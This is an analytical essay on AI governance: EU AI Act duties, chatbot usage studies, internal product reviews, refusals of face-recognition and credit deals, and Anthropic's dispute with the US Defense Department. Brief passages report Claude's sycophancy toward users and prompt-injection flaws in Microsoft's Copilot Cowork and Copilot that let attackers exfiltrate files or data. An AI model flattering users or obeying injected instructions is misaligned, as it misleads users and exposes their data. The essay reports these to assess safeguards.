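A developer's usage policy sets rules for customers, but under the draft guidelines it also becomes evidence of what the developer intends. Anthropic's ban on using its models to decide whom to arrest would help it show that its products aren't meant for that. Its employment rule could have the opposite effect, because allowing customers to rank job candidates if a qualified person reviews the result suggests that Anthropic expects some of them to do so.

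This matters little when a software firm builds a recruitment tool on Claude, since the firm is the tool's provider and the tool's purpose is obvious. It matters more if a recruiter pastes CVs into Anthropic's own chatbot. The Commission wants concrete limits. Anthropic could cite its policy, which requires users to follow local law and includes a warning that its products may not suit every use, but those statements are general.

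The draft therefore gives developers a reason to ban such uses outright, at least in Europe, instead of allowing them with safeguards. That would simplify developers' legal position, but it could leave job applicants worse off, because the policy would no longer require recruiters who ignore the ban to check the rankings or tell applicants that AI was involved.

### When the customer becomes the provider

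Under Article 25(1) of the AI Act, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party can take on a provider's duties in three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The supermarket would do this if it offered the recruitment tool to other shops under its own brand, though a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. Retraining the recruitment tool to predict which applicants will stay longest might qualify.
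- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the supermarket ranks its 600 applicants with an ordinary chatbot. If the chatbot's developer clearly excluded recruitment, the supermarket has given it a new purpose and may become its provider. If the developer advertised it for any office task and excluded nothing, the chatbot was already high-risk and the supermarket is only a deployer. The developer's wording therefore determines who owes the provider's duties, even though the supermarket does the same thing in both cases.

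The supermarket would have trouble meeting a provider's duties, even if it is fair that whoever chooses a use should answer for it. It has never seen the chatbot's training data and can't write technical documentation for a system it didn't build. Its head office may not know that a store manager has tried this. It is unclear whether one manager's experiment is enough to change a system's intended purpose, or whether the company has to adopt the practice first. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with more detail on when each of the three situations applies.

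### What people do with chatbots

Developers can also count what people do with a system once it is on the market. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2025. Software removed identifying details, then labelled each conversation with one of 30 topics and an intent, such as seeking advice. No researcher read the conversations. On phones, health and fitness was the most common topic at every hour and in every month. The study ranks topics without giving their shares, so it can't show how much phone use concerned health.

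In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 by intent. Nearly one in five were personal. About 11% concerned symptoms, test results and similar worries, and 8% concerned the care of a condition. One in seven of these personal conversations were about somebody else, such as a child or a parent.

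The true share is probably higher, because the classifier treated ambiguous questions as requests for general information. Someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, might be a student or a patient who has just started taking it.

Anthropic lists interpreting a person's symptoms as a high-risk use, and people evidently ask general chatbots to do it in large numbers. Microsoft can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee this use after publishing these figures. It released them the same week it launched Copilot Health, its product for such questions (Fortune, 2026).

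Even when a developer labels a use accurately, it can miss the risk. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from users in four countries of the Global South. About one in four conversations that looked safe on their own were unsafe for the person asking. Fitness conversations seemed among the safest, but were among the riskiest once the researchers took users' medical conditions into account. Anthropic exempts educational content about exercise from its high-risk rules. That is reasonable for a general article, but the same advice could endanger a reader with a heart condition.

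People's uses of ChatGPT seem to broaden over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of different tasks they had tried. This count is cumulative, so it could not fall, but a doubling still makes a customer's first month a poor guide to their later use.

However, developers have usually seen a task before, even if it is new to the user. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that the ten most common tasks on its Claude.ai chatbot fell from 24% to 19% of traffic over three months, but almost all the tasks in the latest sample had appeared in an earlier one. A developer can therefore know the overall mix of uses fairly well but have little idea what a particular customer will do next.

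How much use counts as high-stakes depends heavily on the definition. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of conversations, users asked what to do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these. People asked about drug doses, infant care and immigration, and some said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

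A Stanford research group asked a different question and got a much larger figure. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) described in August, the group found that over half of conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The two findings are compatible because a lawyer who has Claude draft a client's contract, for example, is delegating a consequential task without asking for guidance about her own life.

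### Who is missing from the data

Business use is the largest gap in the evidence. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) studied Microsoft's business customers, but most of the large studies, including the one described in OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, cover individual accounts.

| Data | Sample | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | 37.5 million conversations, January to September 2025 | Business and education accounts |
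| Microsoft, business Copilot | 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026 | Educational institutions; data under the EU Data Boundary |
| OpenAI, individual ChatGPT accounts | 1.8 million conversations, July 2024 to December 2025 | Business accounts; under-18s; banned users; deleted chats; people who opted out of model training |
| Anthropic, personal guidance | 1 million Claude.ai conversations, March and April 2026 | Products that customers build on Claude |

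Employers, lenders and welfare offices mostly use business accounts or products that other firms have built. The studies therefore reveal far more about a person asking about a rash than about a supermarket screening 600 job applicants. Microsoft's business study comes closest to covering such organizations, but it excludes data that the company keeps within Europe for its customers there, who are the most likely to need the AI Act's categories.

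OpenAI's latest figures, in *Signals individual data* (2026), run to September 2026 but still exclude business accounts and its coding agent Codex. Leaving out banned users and minors protects privacy and avoids some legal problems, but it also removes some of the people most likely to misuse a chatbot and some of those most easily hurt by one.

Anthropic's June usage report covers only software that connects directly to its service, so it leaves out customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

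### Review before release and monitoring after it

A review before release can prevent harm altogether, and the team can still change the design easily. But reviewers have to know what to look for. Anthropic gives this limitation as a reason for building Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, which groups real conversations by topic without a preset list of topics. If thousands of people start using a chatbot for something nobody predicted, that use can appear as its own group.

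Monitoring can also show when a high-risk use is most common. Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal tax advice is on its high-risk list, and a sample from one week in May would have missed this peak. Anthropic used to rely on seven-day samples but now collects a small share of conversations every day.

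A developer can use what it learns from one model to help train the next. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Claude did this in 9% of the conversations but in 25% of those about relationships, often after the user had objected to its first answer. The company wrote training exercises based on those patterns. In a test that started from conversations where older models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. Anthropic also changed other things between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the exercises.

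By the time monitoring finds that a system has given bad advice, some users have already followed it. The developer usually can't tell what happened to them, because transcripts don't record what users do after the conversation. Samples also miss rare uses. Each outside group in Anthropic's pilot analysed roughly 250,000 conversations. If one conversation in a million involves a dangerous new use, a random sample of that size has about a 78% chance of containing no examples of it.

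A system that looks for unsafe medical advice can intrude heavily on privacy, because it has to process the personal details in users' conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found explicit personal health information in 21% of the ChatGPT conversations it studied. About 8% of those disclosures concerned stigmatised conditions, a category that includes mental illness, drug use and sexually transmitted infections. Another 632 conversations contained direct identifiers such as patient numbers.

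Developers limit the intrusion by removing names, having software classify the text, and showing researchers only totals. OpenAI also uses differential privacy, which adds small random errors to its published figures so that nobody can reliably work out what one person wrote.

These protections make mistakes harder to find. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody can read the conversations to check. The company had the outside researchers practise on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic. The privacy reviews also made the pilot slow and expensive.

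A developer can't stop an individual customer's misuse with usage totals alone. It might learn that 0.1% of conversations involve ranking job applicants without learning which employers skip the required human review. To enforce that requirement, it would have to trace conversations to individual accounts and examine them more closely. A hospital or bank could reasonably object to that, even if it follows every rule. Review before release doesn't involve reading customers' conversations, so it makes sense to use it for dangers the developer already knows about and to reserve close monitoring for those it can't predict.

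### Agents that change after approval

A reviewer approves an office agent with particular tools, permissions and memories, all of which can change later. Suppose an employer buys an agent to schedule meetings. Over six months, it records that one employee keeps moving meetings because of hospital appointments. The employer then connects it to the personnel files and asks who should lead a long project. The agent can now bring health information into an employment decision, even though nobody has changed the model.

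Microsoft acknowledges in its 2026 report that one-off assessments work less well for agents. Developers used to assess one model, its training data and a defined use. Much of an agent's risk depends on what it can access, what it remembers and how it combines actions. Microsoft's teams must update an impact assessment when they add an intended use, but in this example the customer added the use.

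Agent sessions also contain fewer clues about their purpose. According to Anthropic, the median conversation that produces a blog post in its chat and office products has 13 rounds of discussion, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, its coding agent, has a single human instruction. A monitoring system would have much less human text to use in inferring what the person wanted.

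Microsoft has responded by moving more of its checks to when the agent is running. It has also revised its rules on what systems may remember about users. Customers can give each agent a verifiable identity, specify which tools and data it may use, and require a person to approve sensitive or irreversible actions. Administrators can see records of an agent's actions and block the agent. Microsoft has also released tools that turn a customer's written rules for an agent into tests, which the employer could rerun after connecting the personnel files.

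Anthropic's rule makes users responsible for their agents. This is reasonable when the employer decides what to connect, but a small firm may not realise what its agent has retained.

Controls of this kind are better at restricting actions than purposes. An approval step can stop an agent from sending an email or deleting a file, but it can't easily distinguish opening two personnel files to update addresses from opening them to help decide which employee to dismiss. The employer could block the agent from personnel files, but then someone would have to update the addresses by hand.

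## Do reviews change what is released or sold?

Classifying a use correctly achieves little unless the review that follows can change the product. Defenders of reviews therefore need to point to products that a review changed or kept from being released.

Developers have described enough cases to show that reviews sometimes change what is released or sold, but the review's effect is much clearer in some cases than in others.

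| Outcome | Example | Did the review make the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Google's cloud business turned down a credit-scoring project in 2020 | Yes, because the business had wanted to enter that market |
| Narrowed | Microsoft supported face recognition inside a prison but not at traffic stops | Yes, because the customer had asked for both |
| Delayed | Microsoft debated a synthetic voice service for more than two years | Probably |
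| Released with safeguards | Microsoft's office agent asks before it sends an email | Unclear, because the product team might have added this anyway |
| Withdrawn | Microsoft began removing emotion recognition from its face analysis service in 2022 | Partly, because outsiders had criticised such tools for years |

Refusals are the most convincing, since a company that turns down a paying customer gives something up.

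### Copilot Cowork

Microsoft's office agent, Copilot Cowork, qualified for sensitive-use review because it can act on its own. The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses, to identify the agent's main risks, including jailbreaks and unreliable work.

The product team then tested whether Cowork resisted attacks, avoided harmful output, kept to its task and based its work on relevant material. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" in these areas, but it gives no scores and doesn't say what it compared Cowork with, so customers can't tell how often attacks still succeed.

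The team added several safeguards to those already in Microsoft's office software. The most important is that Cowork normally asks for approval before sending or changing anything. It also marks its output, including emails, as AI-assisted.

Microsoft released its Cowork agent to customers in its Frontier programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. In May, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described a gap in the approval step. Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without the user's approval, and an attacker could exploit those messages to obtain files.

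The approval step was one of the main protections against this sort of attack, though the gap is understandable because an email to oneself looks like the safest kind to exempt. The case is stronger evidence for the staged release than for the review, because the problem became public before Microsoft offered the agent to all its customers.

However, Microsoft might have released Cowork in stages even without a sensitive-use review. It offered its general reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to a few customers before a public preview in August 2026, and it tested the programming assistant GitHub Copilot with a few of its own teams before giving it to more. Cowork's refusal to evaluate individual employees seems the safeguard most likely to have come from the reviewers. Some managers would probably like Cowork to make these evaluations, but they would directly affect people's life opportunities,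 which is one of Microsoft's triggers for a sensitive-use review.

### Copilot Health

People ask Microsoft's consumer products, including its search engine Bing, more than 50 million health questions a day. Copilot Health is a separate space in the Copilot chatbot for these questions.

The product team designed a response to each of the two main risks the sensitive-use review identified. It adopted published criteria from the US National Academy of Medicine for judging health information, so that the chatbot's answers would be based on credible sources. The chatbot also shows information cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments.

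The other response deals with important facts that users leave out. If the user agrees, Copilot Health asks follow-up questions, such as how long a symptom has lasted or how bad it is.

Before release, clinical and safety experts helped design large-scale automated tests. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. Testers also tried to provoke rare failures.

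Microsoft describes who did this work but not what they found. The number of answers they checked matters as much as the number of clinicians. Suppose each of the 250 clinicians had read 20 answers and none of the 5,000 was dangerous. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about three in 5,000. If the product answered a million questions a day, up to about 600 of those answers could be dangerous. Human testing on this scale can find common faults but can't show that serious ones are rare enough.

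Microsoft limited the first release to selected American adults because its user research before the launch had involved similar people. This is sensible, because a product tested with American adults might misjudge a teenager's question or recommend care that another country doesn't offer. But the age limit applies only to the user, and some adults ask on behalf of a child.

People were also asking the ordinary Copilot chatbot about their health long before Copilot Health existed, and they still can. Copilot Health reduces harm only if it gives better answers than whatever its users would otherwise consult. Microsoft could test this by asking both versions of Copilot the same questions and having clinicians grade the answers without knowing which version produced them.

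### Face recognition

The best-known refusals are older and mostly concern face recognition. Google decided in 2018 not to offer general-purpose face recognition for other companies to build on, although it saw business opportunities.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in a talk at Stanford University that the company had refused two requests for facial recognition, GeekWire reported. One came from a California law enforcement agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over, and the other from a city in another country that wanted to use the technology on cameras in public spaces. Microsoft was willing to meet a third request, from an American prison.

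Microsoft has given other accounts of what may be the same story. Its training material describes one agency that asked about both traffic stops and prisons. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* covers the company's 2023 account, in which a California police department wanted real-time face recognition through body and dashboard cameras, a use Microsoft called "premature". According to Claims Journal (2019), a spokesman declined to name the customers Microsoft had turned down. Outsiders therefore can't be sure how many separate refusals these accounts describe, and a count of published cases may include the same one three times.

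The reviewers objected to the patrol use because they thought neither the technology nor the rules and institutions around it were mature enough to limit the harm when it misidentified someone. A mistake at the roadside could lead to a wrongful arrest, and Microsoft cites research showing that such systems misidentify women and minorities more often.

In June 2020 Microsoft adopted a wider rule. Smith said the company wouldn't sell face recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law on it "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). Microsoft's earlier reviews may have helped lead to this decision, but Amazon had announced its own restrictions the day before, and IBM had also acted, so it is hard to separate the influence of internal reviewers from that of public pressure.

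### Credit, fevers and synthetic voices

Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) gives the most detailed account of early refusals at several companies, based on interviews with the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM.

In September 2020 a financial firm wanted Google's cloud business to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted to enter it. But the following month a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers unanimously rejected the project, reasoning that a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. The committee told sales staff to skip every deal involving creditworthiness until someone had solved that problem.

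Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a customer asked IBM for face recognition that could spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's ethics board declined the request because staff could check people by hand without keeping photographs of them. In cases like this, engineers may not think to ask whether the customer needs AI at all. IBM later stopped offering face recognition altogether.

Microsoft's reviewers debated Custom Neural Voice, its service for copying a person's voice, for more than two years and consulted Smith about it. Their worries included faked recordings of politicians. Microsoft fully released the service in February 2021, but a team including trained Responsible AI Champs had to approve each purchase. The delay temporarily kept the technology from Microsoft's customers and from some people who were losing their voices. A count of prevented harms would leave out the effect on those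 people.

Executives can also stop projects without a formal committee. An executive at LivePerson, which makes customer-service chat software, told Fortune (2021) that he had cancelled AI projects there and at earlier employers. The projects used customers' data to predict their behaviour, and he believed people should approve such uses of their data. A committee at one of these firms might have taken credit for a decision he would have made anyway.

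### The withdrawal of emotion recognition

Reviews can also lead a company to remove a product it already sells. In 2020, a company-wide panel at Google held back new services for detecting emotions, partly because facial expressions mean different things in different cultures. Reuters reported that the following year, one of Google's cloud committees began reviewing a 2015 service that labeled photographs of people as showing joy, sorrow, anger or surprise.

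Microsoft went further in June 2022, announcing that its Azure Face service would no longer infer people's emotions, or characteristics such as age and gender. It had concluded that experts didn't agree on what emotions are and that nobody could reliably infer them from expressions across the whole population. New customers were denied these features immediately, but existing customers could use them until 30 June 2023, according to Engadget's *Microsoft will phase out facial recognition AI that could detect emotions*. Microsoft also kept the technology for some accessibility tools.

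At the same time, the company began requiring customers to apply for access to face recognition and explain their purpose (Fortune, 2022). The article gives the example of Uber, which used the technology to check that drivers matched their accounts.

*Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* (Hill, 2022) reports that activists and academics had said for years that companies shouldn't sell such tools. Microsoft accepted some of their criticisms. The link between expressions and emotions was no better understood when Microsoft first sold its feature for inferring emotions, so a thorough review then could have reached the same conclusion and spared people years of dubious judgements about their faces.

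The withdrawal was also narrower than many headlines suggested. It applied only to Azure Face, according to Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*. For other systems said to read emotions, Microsoft promised careful analysis, a much weaker commitment than withdrawal.

### After the early decisions

Legislators have since regulated several of the same uses. The EU AI Act restricts emotion recognition and police use of live face recognition. Its high-risk duties for systems that evaluate creditworthiness will apply from December 2027, more than seven years after Google's committee voted, and until then borrowers depend on firms choosing to be careful.

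Voluntary refusals can also be temporary. In 2020, Google's committee told its sales staff that the company hoped to develop credit applications someday. Google has since dropped its public list of applications it would not pursue.

Synthetic speech is now an ordinary feature of chatbots. When Microsoft added a spoken version of Copilot in October 2024, it did not spend years debating whether to offer the technology, as it once had. Its reviewers arranged for internal and external teams to attack the product, and worked on tests of whether it could imitate a real person. Microsoft explained the following year that the product team then added a mechanism that blocks speech if it differs too much from the voices Copilot offers. This safeguard restricts less than refusing to offer the technology would, but if it works, it protects people in every conversation.

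### Faults in reviewed products

Outside researchers and customers provide a partial check on the companies' accounts by finding faults that reviews missed.

An independent body had certified the management system behind Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat service under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. In January 2026 Microsoft identified a bug that let the chat service summarise confidential emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders. The bug bypassed the labels and rules meant to protect those emails, and a fix followed in February, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026). The certificate wasn't false, but it didn't prove that the product was safe. Auditors had examined whether Microsoft had a sound process for managing AI, and a company with a sound process can still release faulty software.

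Security researchers at the firm Varonis found a critical flaw in the consumer and business versions of Copilot. An attacker could extract a user's data with a specially made link (OECD, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, 2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2026.

Other outside researchers showed that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in the customer's audit log. Microsoft, which had a second set of records, searched more than 90 million security logs and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the problem. It couldn't have done that search in a review before release, so good record-keeping was the more useful safeguard here.

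In 2025 Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 reports of possible problems, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classified 13% of its cases as "AI-derived harm" (roughly 80, if that share refers to the 600) and 28% as not being vulnerabilities. These totals don't separate products that had a sensitive-use review from those that didn't. A rise in reports or cases could mean that more people were using the products or looking for flaws.

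Incident records are much better at revealing security flaws than unfair treatment. A researcher can find a security flaw in Copilot by buying a subscription and attacking the product. Bias in a recruitment tool shows up only in results across many applicants, which usually only the employer or the tool's provider has. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that a reviewed hiring tool is fair.

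### What insiders can establish

The executives Reuters interviewed knew how their committees had decided, but they had a reason to describe the cases that reflected best on their companies. Rights activists told Reuters that internal committees can't be truly independent and that competition limits how much they reveal. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe thought a transparent, independent committee could be better than any other solution but didn't think one was realistic.

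The product team is a better source on whether the review changed anything, because its members know what they had planned. An interviewer could ask Cowork's engineers whether the approval step was in their first design, or ask Google's sales staff how close they were to signing the credit contract. Reviewers could say which of their recommendations the business rejected. Former employees can speak more freely about these disagreements, but some may have left because they lost one, and each saw only some of the cases.

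Documents written at the time would be more reliable than memories. Comparing a dated design from before the review with the released product would show what changed, and a record of the discussion could show who asked for the changes.

### The missing refusal rate

Microsoft's totals for sensitive-use cases count submissions, so they don't show how many projects the reviewers refused, if any. The company has said only that it sometimes advises teams not to proceed.

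Even a published refusal rate would need clear definitions. Microsoft declined to support face recognition at traffic stops and then explained the problems to the agency. Microsoft says the agency then decided not to pursue the idea. One company might record this as a refusal, another as a withdrawal by the customer, and a third as an approval with changes, because the prison trial went ahead.

A low refusal rate could also be a sign of success. Suppose staff submit 100 projects in a year, and reviewers refuse only the five for credit scoring and ban that use from then on. The next year, staff know about the ban and submit 95 projects, none for credit scoring, and all of them pass. The refusal rate has fallen from 5% to zero, but the ban still keeps the company out of credit scoring.

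A refusal by one company doesn't necessarily prevent the harm. If Microsoft refuses to sell face recognition to the police, they may buy it from a less careful supplier and use it at traffic stops anyway. To know whether the refusal reduced harm, someone would have to find out what the customer did next.

### Figures that would settle more of the question

Developers could publish several kinds of figures without naming their customers:

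| Question | Useful figure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How often do reviews stop or change a project? | Cases refused, narrowed, delayed, approved with changes and approved unchanged | Staff may stop submitting projects they expect reviewers to refuse |
| What did the review add? | Safeguards that were missing from the design at submission | Teams may leave out obvious safeguards so that reviewers can "add" them |
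| Do the safeguards work? | Rates of successful attacks or dangerous errors before and after | Test cases may not resemble real use |
| Did harm fall? | Serious incidents per million uses in reviewed and similar unreviewed products | Reviewed products are usually riskier to begin with |
| Did the customer go elsewhere? | Follow-up on refused projects after a year | Customers may not answer |

Microsoft came close to publishing the third kind of figure for Smart Impression, its tool for drafting part of a radiologist's report. More than 100 radiologists used the tool for 40,000 reports in a private trial. The product team tracked errors, such as a finding that wasn't in the original report or a missing location in the body, and used the radiologists' edits and comments to improve the model. But Microsoft published only the rate at which radiologists accepted the drafts, and left out the error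 rate.

Comparing incidents needs the most care, because reviewers choose the riskier products. Reviewed products might have twice as many incidents as unreviewed ones even if the reviews prevented many others. A fairer comparison would be between projects that narrowly qualified for review and projects that narrowly missed it. Their risks should be similar, so a large difference in later incidents would be reasonable evidence that the reviews had an effect.

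A company could get stronger evidence by choosing at random which borderline projects get the full review, while still reviewing every project that clearly meets a trigger. It would then track complaints, errors and incidents in all the borderline projects. With only a few dozen of these a year, it might need several years to detect a difference in serious harm. It could learn much sooner whether full review led projects to launch later, with more safeguards, or not at all.

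## Who should have the last word on a use?

When a company refuses a sale, as Microsoft did over face recognition at traffic stops, it does not settle whether the technology will be used that way. Who has the last word matters more when one party can overrule or punish another, as the US government tried to do to Anthropic in 2026.

### Four candidates

The developer knows best how the system fails, because it has tested the model and seen its mistakes across many customers. It can also often stop a use everywhere at once. A hospital that has had a diagnostic tool for a month has neither advantage. But knowing how often a model makes mistakes isn't enough to decide how many are acceptable, and the developer earns money when it approves a use.

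The customer knows the circumstances and answers for the result. If a hospital's software recommends the wrong dose, the hospital has to answer to the patient and perhaps a court. Its doctors can also judge whether an imperfect tool is still better than what they do now. This argument for letting the customer decide is weaker for a supermarket that ranks job applicants, because a bad ranking mostly harms people who aren't its customers or staff.

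Legislators have a mandate that no company has. Voters can remove them, and their rules apply to every supplier. But governments also buy a lot of AI, and an army that decides whether its own purchase is acceptable is acting as a customer, whatever mandate its government has.

Outside reviewers don't lose a sale by rejecting a product, and those who examine several companies' products can notice when one has unusually weak safeguards. But they depend on the developer for access and often for their fee. EU law uses them sparingly. Its 2026 amendment clarifies that a product doesn't need an outside examination just because it contains high-risk AI. Manufacturers can still rely on official standards instead where product law allows it. When a system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment before sale, the European Commission will be responsible for it, so the state will also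 be the reviewer.

Giving all four a veto would catch more dangerous uses but block many harmless ones. Suppose each party misses 30% of dangerous projects and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. Fewer than 1% of the dangerous projects would get past all four (0.3⁴ = 0.0081), but nearly 19% of the harmless ones would be stopped (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185). In practice, more of the dangerous projects would get through, because the other three parties rely heavily on what the developer tells them and would repeat some of its mistakes.

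### Providers that exempt themselves

A provider that claims one of the EU AI Act's four exceptions must document its reasons and register the system. Public authorities can overrule the provider, so they formally rank above it. But they will examine only some of these decisions, and they can't question the ones they don't know about.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement but keeping the documentation requirement. It argued that registration was costly and disproportionate. Software that only indexes benefit files, for example, does not count as a significant risk under the law, and registering it publicly would not make it safer. Authorities could still have requested the written assessment.

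Civil society groups objected that providers could then exempt themselves from the high-risk rules without anyone outside the company knowing. A job applicant, for example, wouldn't know there was an exemption to challenge.

Parliament and the member states' governments kept the registration but reduced the information it requires. In the preamble to the amendment, they called registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability but accepted that the requirements should be more proportionate.

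The objectors had the better argument. Under either version, the provider had to decide whether an exception applied and write down the reasons, which is probably most of the work. A short public entry adds little to that work and makes checking much easier. Suppose 400 registered systems claim an exception and 40 of them shouldn't. An authority with time to examine 50 could pick them at random and expect to find about five mistakes, enough to show that the problem was worth pursuing. Without a register, it would depend mainly on complaints from people who may not know which software affected them.

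The register still has a gap, because a provider registers an exemption only if it realises that its system has a listed purpose. If an engineer wrongly concludes that Annex III doesn't mention the use, the provider registers nothing, and there is no public record of the mistake.

Authorities also have to act on what they find. National authorities can ask the AI Office to act on a system that only it supervises. The office should tell them within four months whether it will, but a biased hiring tool could rank many applicants in that time.

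### Anthropic's exception for governments

Anthropic's ordinary rules would make its models of little use to an army. They forbid customers to use the models for developing weapons, operating targeting software or managing a battlefield. They also forbid breaking into computer systems without the owner's permission, which is a large part of what a foreign intelligence agency's hackers do.

The policy lets Anthropic tailor these rules to a government customer's public mission and legal powers. This is reasonable for agencies that can lawfully do things a private citizen can't. But Anthropic alone judges whether the contract's safeguards are adequate, and the policy doesn't commit it to publishing the terms.

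Some of those terms became public through a lawsuit, in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). As of January 2026, the US Department of Defense could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

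Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those bans, and it couldn't see how the department used the model. The version of Claude for national security customers scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring system couldn't block anything.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of related paperwork that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Much of the text is still redacted, so outsiders can't check what limits each company set.

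That autumn the department wanted to put Claude on another of its platforms. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to remove the two bans.

Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for its positions on weapons and surveillance. On weapons, it argued that Claude couldn't yet do the work reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. This is a claim about the system, so the developer's knowledge should carry a lot of weight. On surveillance, it argued mainly that AI makes possible forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. A software company has no special authority on what the law ought to forbid, although it can decline to help. Anthropic also had a technical worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

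The department held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. Commanders answer to an elected president, and they know facts about an operation that they can't share with a contractor. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he objects to the uncertainty that results when the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

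The department's best evidence for this was Under Secretary Emil Michael's account of how exceptions to the bans would work. He stated that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. A commander can plan around a fixed ban, but an exception that requires a phone call gives the company a say in the middle of an operation, even if the company offered the exception to be helpful.

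Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin noted that the government's records didn't show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the task. Before the department took any action, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told it that the company didn't object to that use.

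### What the government did

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin found these threats inconsistent, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was indispensable.

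Anthropic refused on 26 February. The government then took four measures.

| Measure | Legal position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Blocked by Lin |
| Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Blocked by Lin |
| The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a procurement law known as section 3252 | Set aside by Lin on 27 August |
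| The department made a separate designation under a 2018 supply-chain law | Upheld by an appeals court on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The contractor ban went furthest. Read literally, Hegseth's order covered even uses of Claude unrelated to national security. An aircraft manufacturer that used Claude only to draft its staff newsletter would have had to choose between Claude and its military contracts.

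### Two courts, two laws

The two designations rest on different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing, and Congress requires them to be challenged in different courts. In early rulings, Lin temporarily blocked the designation before her on 26 March, but two weeks later the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

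Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found no reasonable basis for thinking Anthropic would do that. The government's rationale rested entirely on a four-page memorandum, and its lawyers had backed away from the suggestion that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said they were "very close here". Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

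The appeals court reached the opposite result by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion in detail. The 2018 law refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working, and the majority held that good intentions don't matter. Anthropic couldn't switch off a model the department already had, but it trained each new version, and the department would eventually need new ones.

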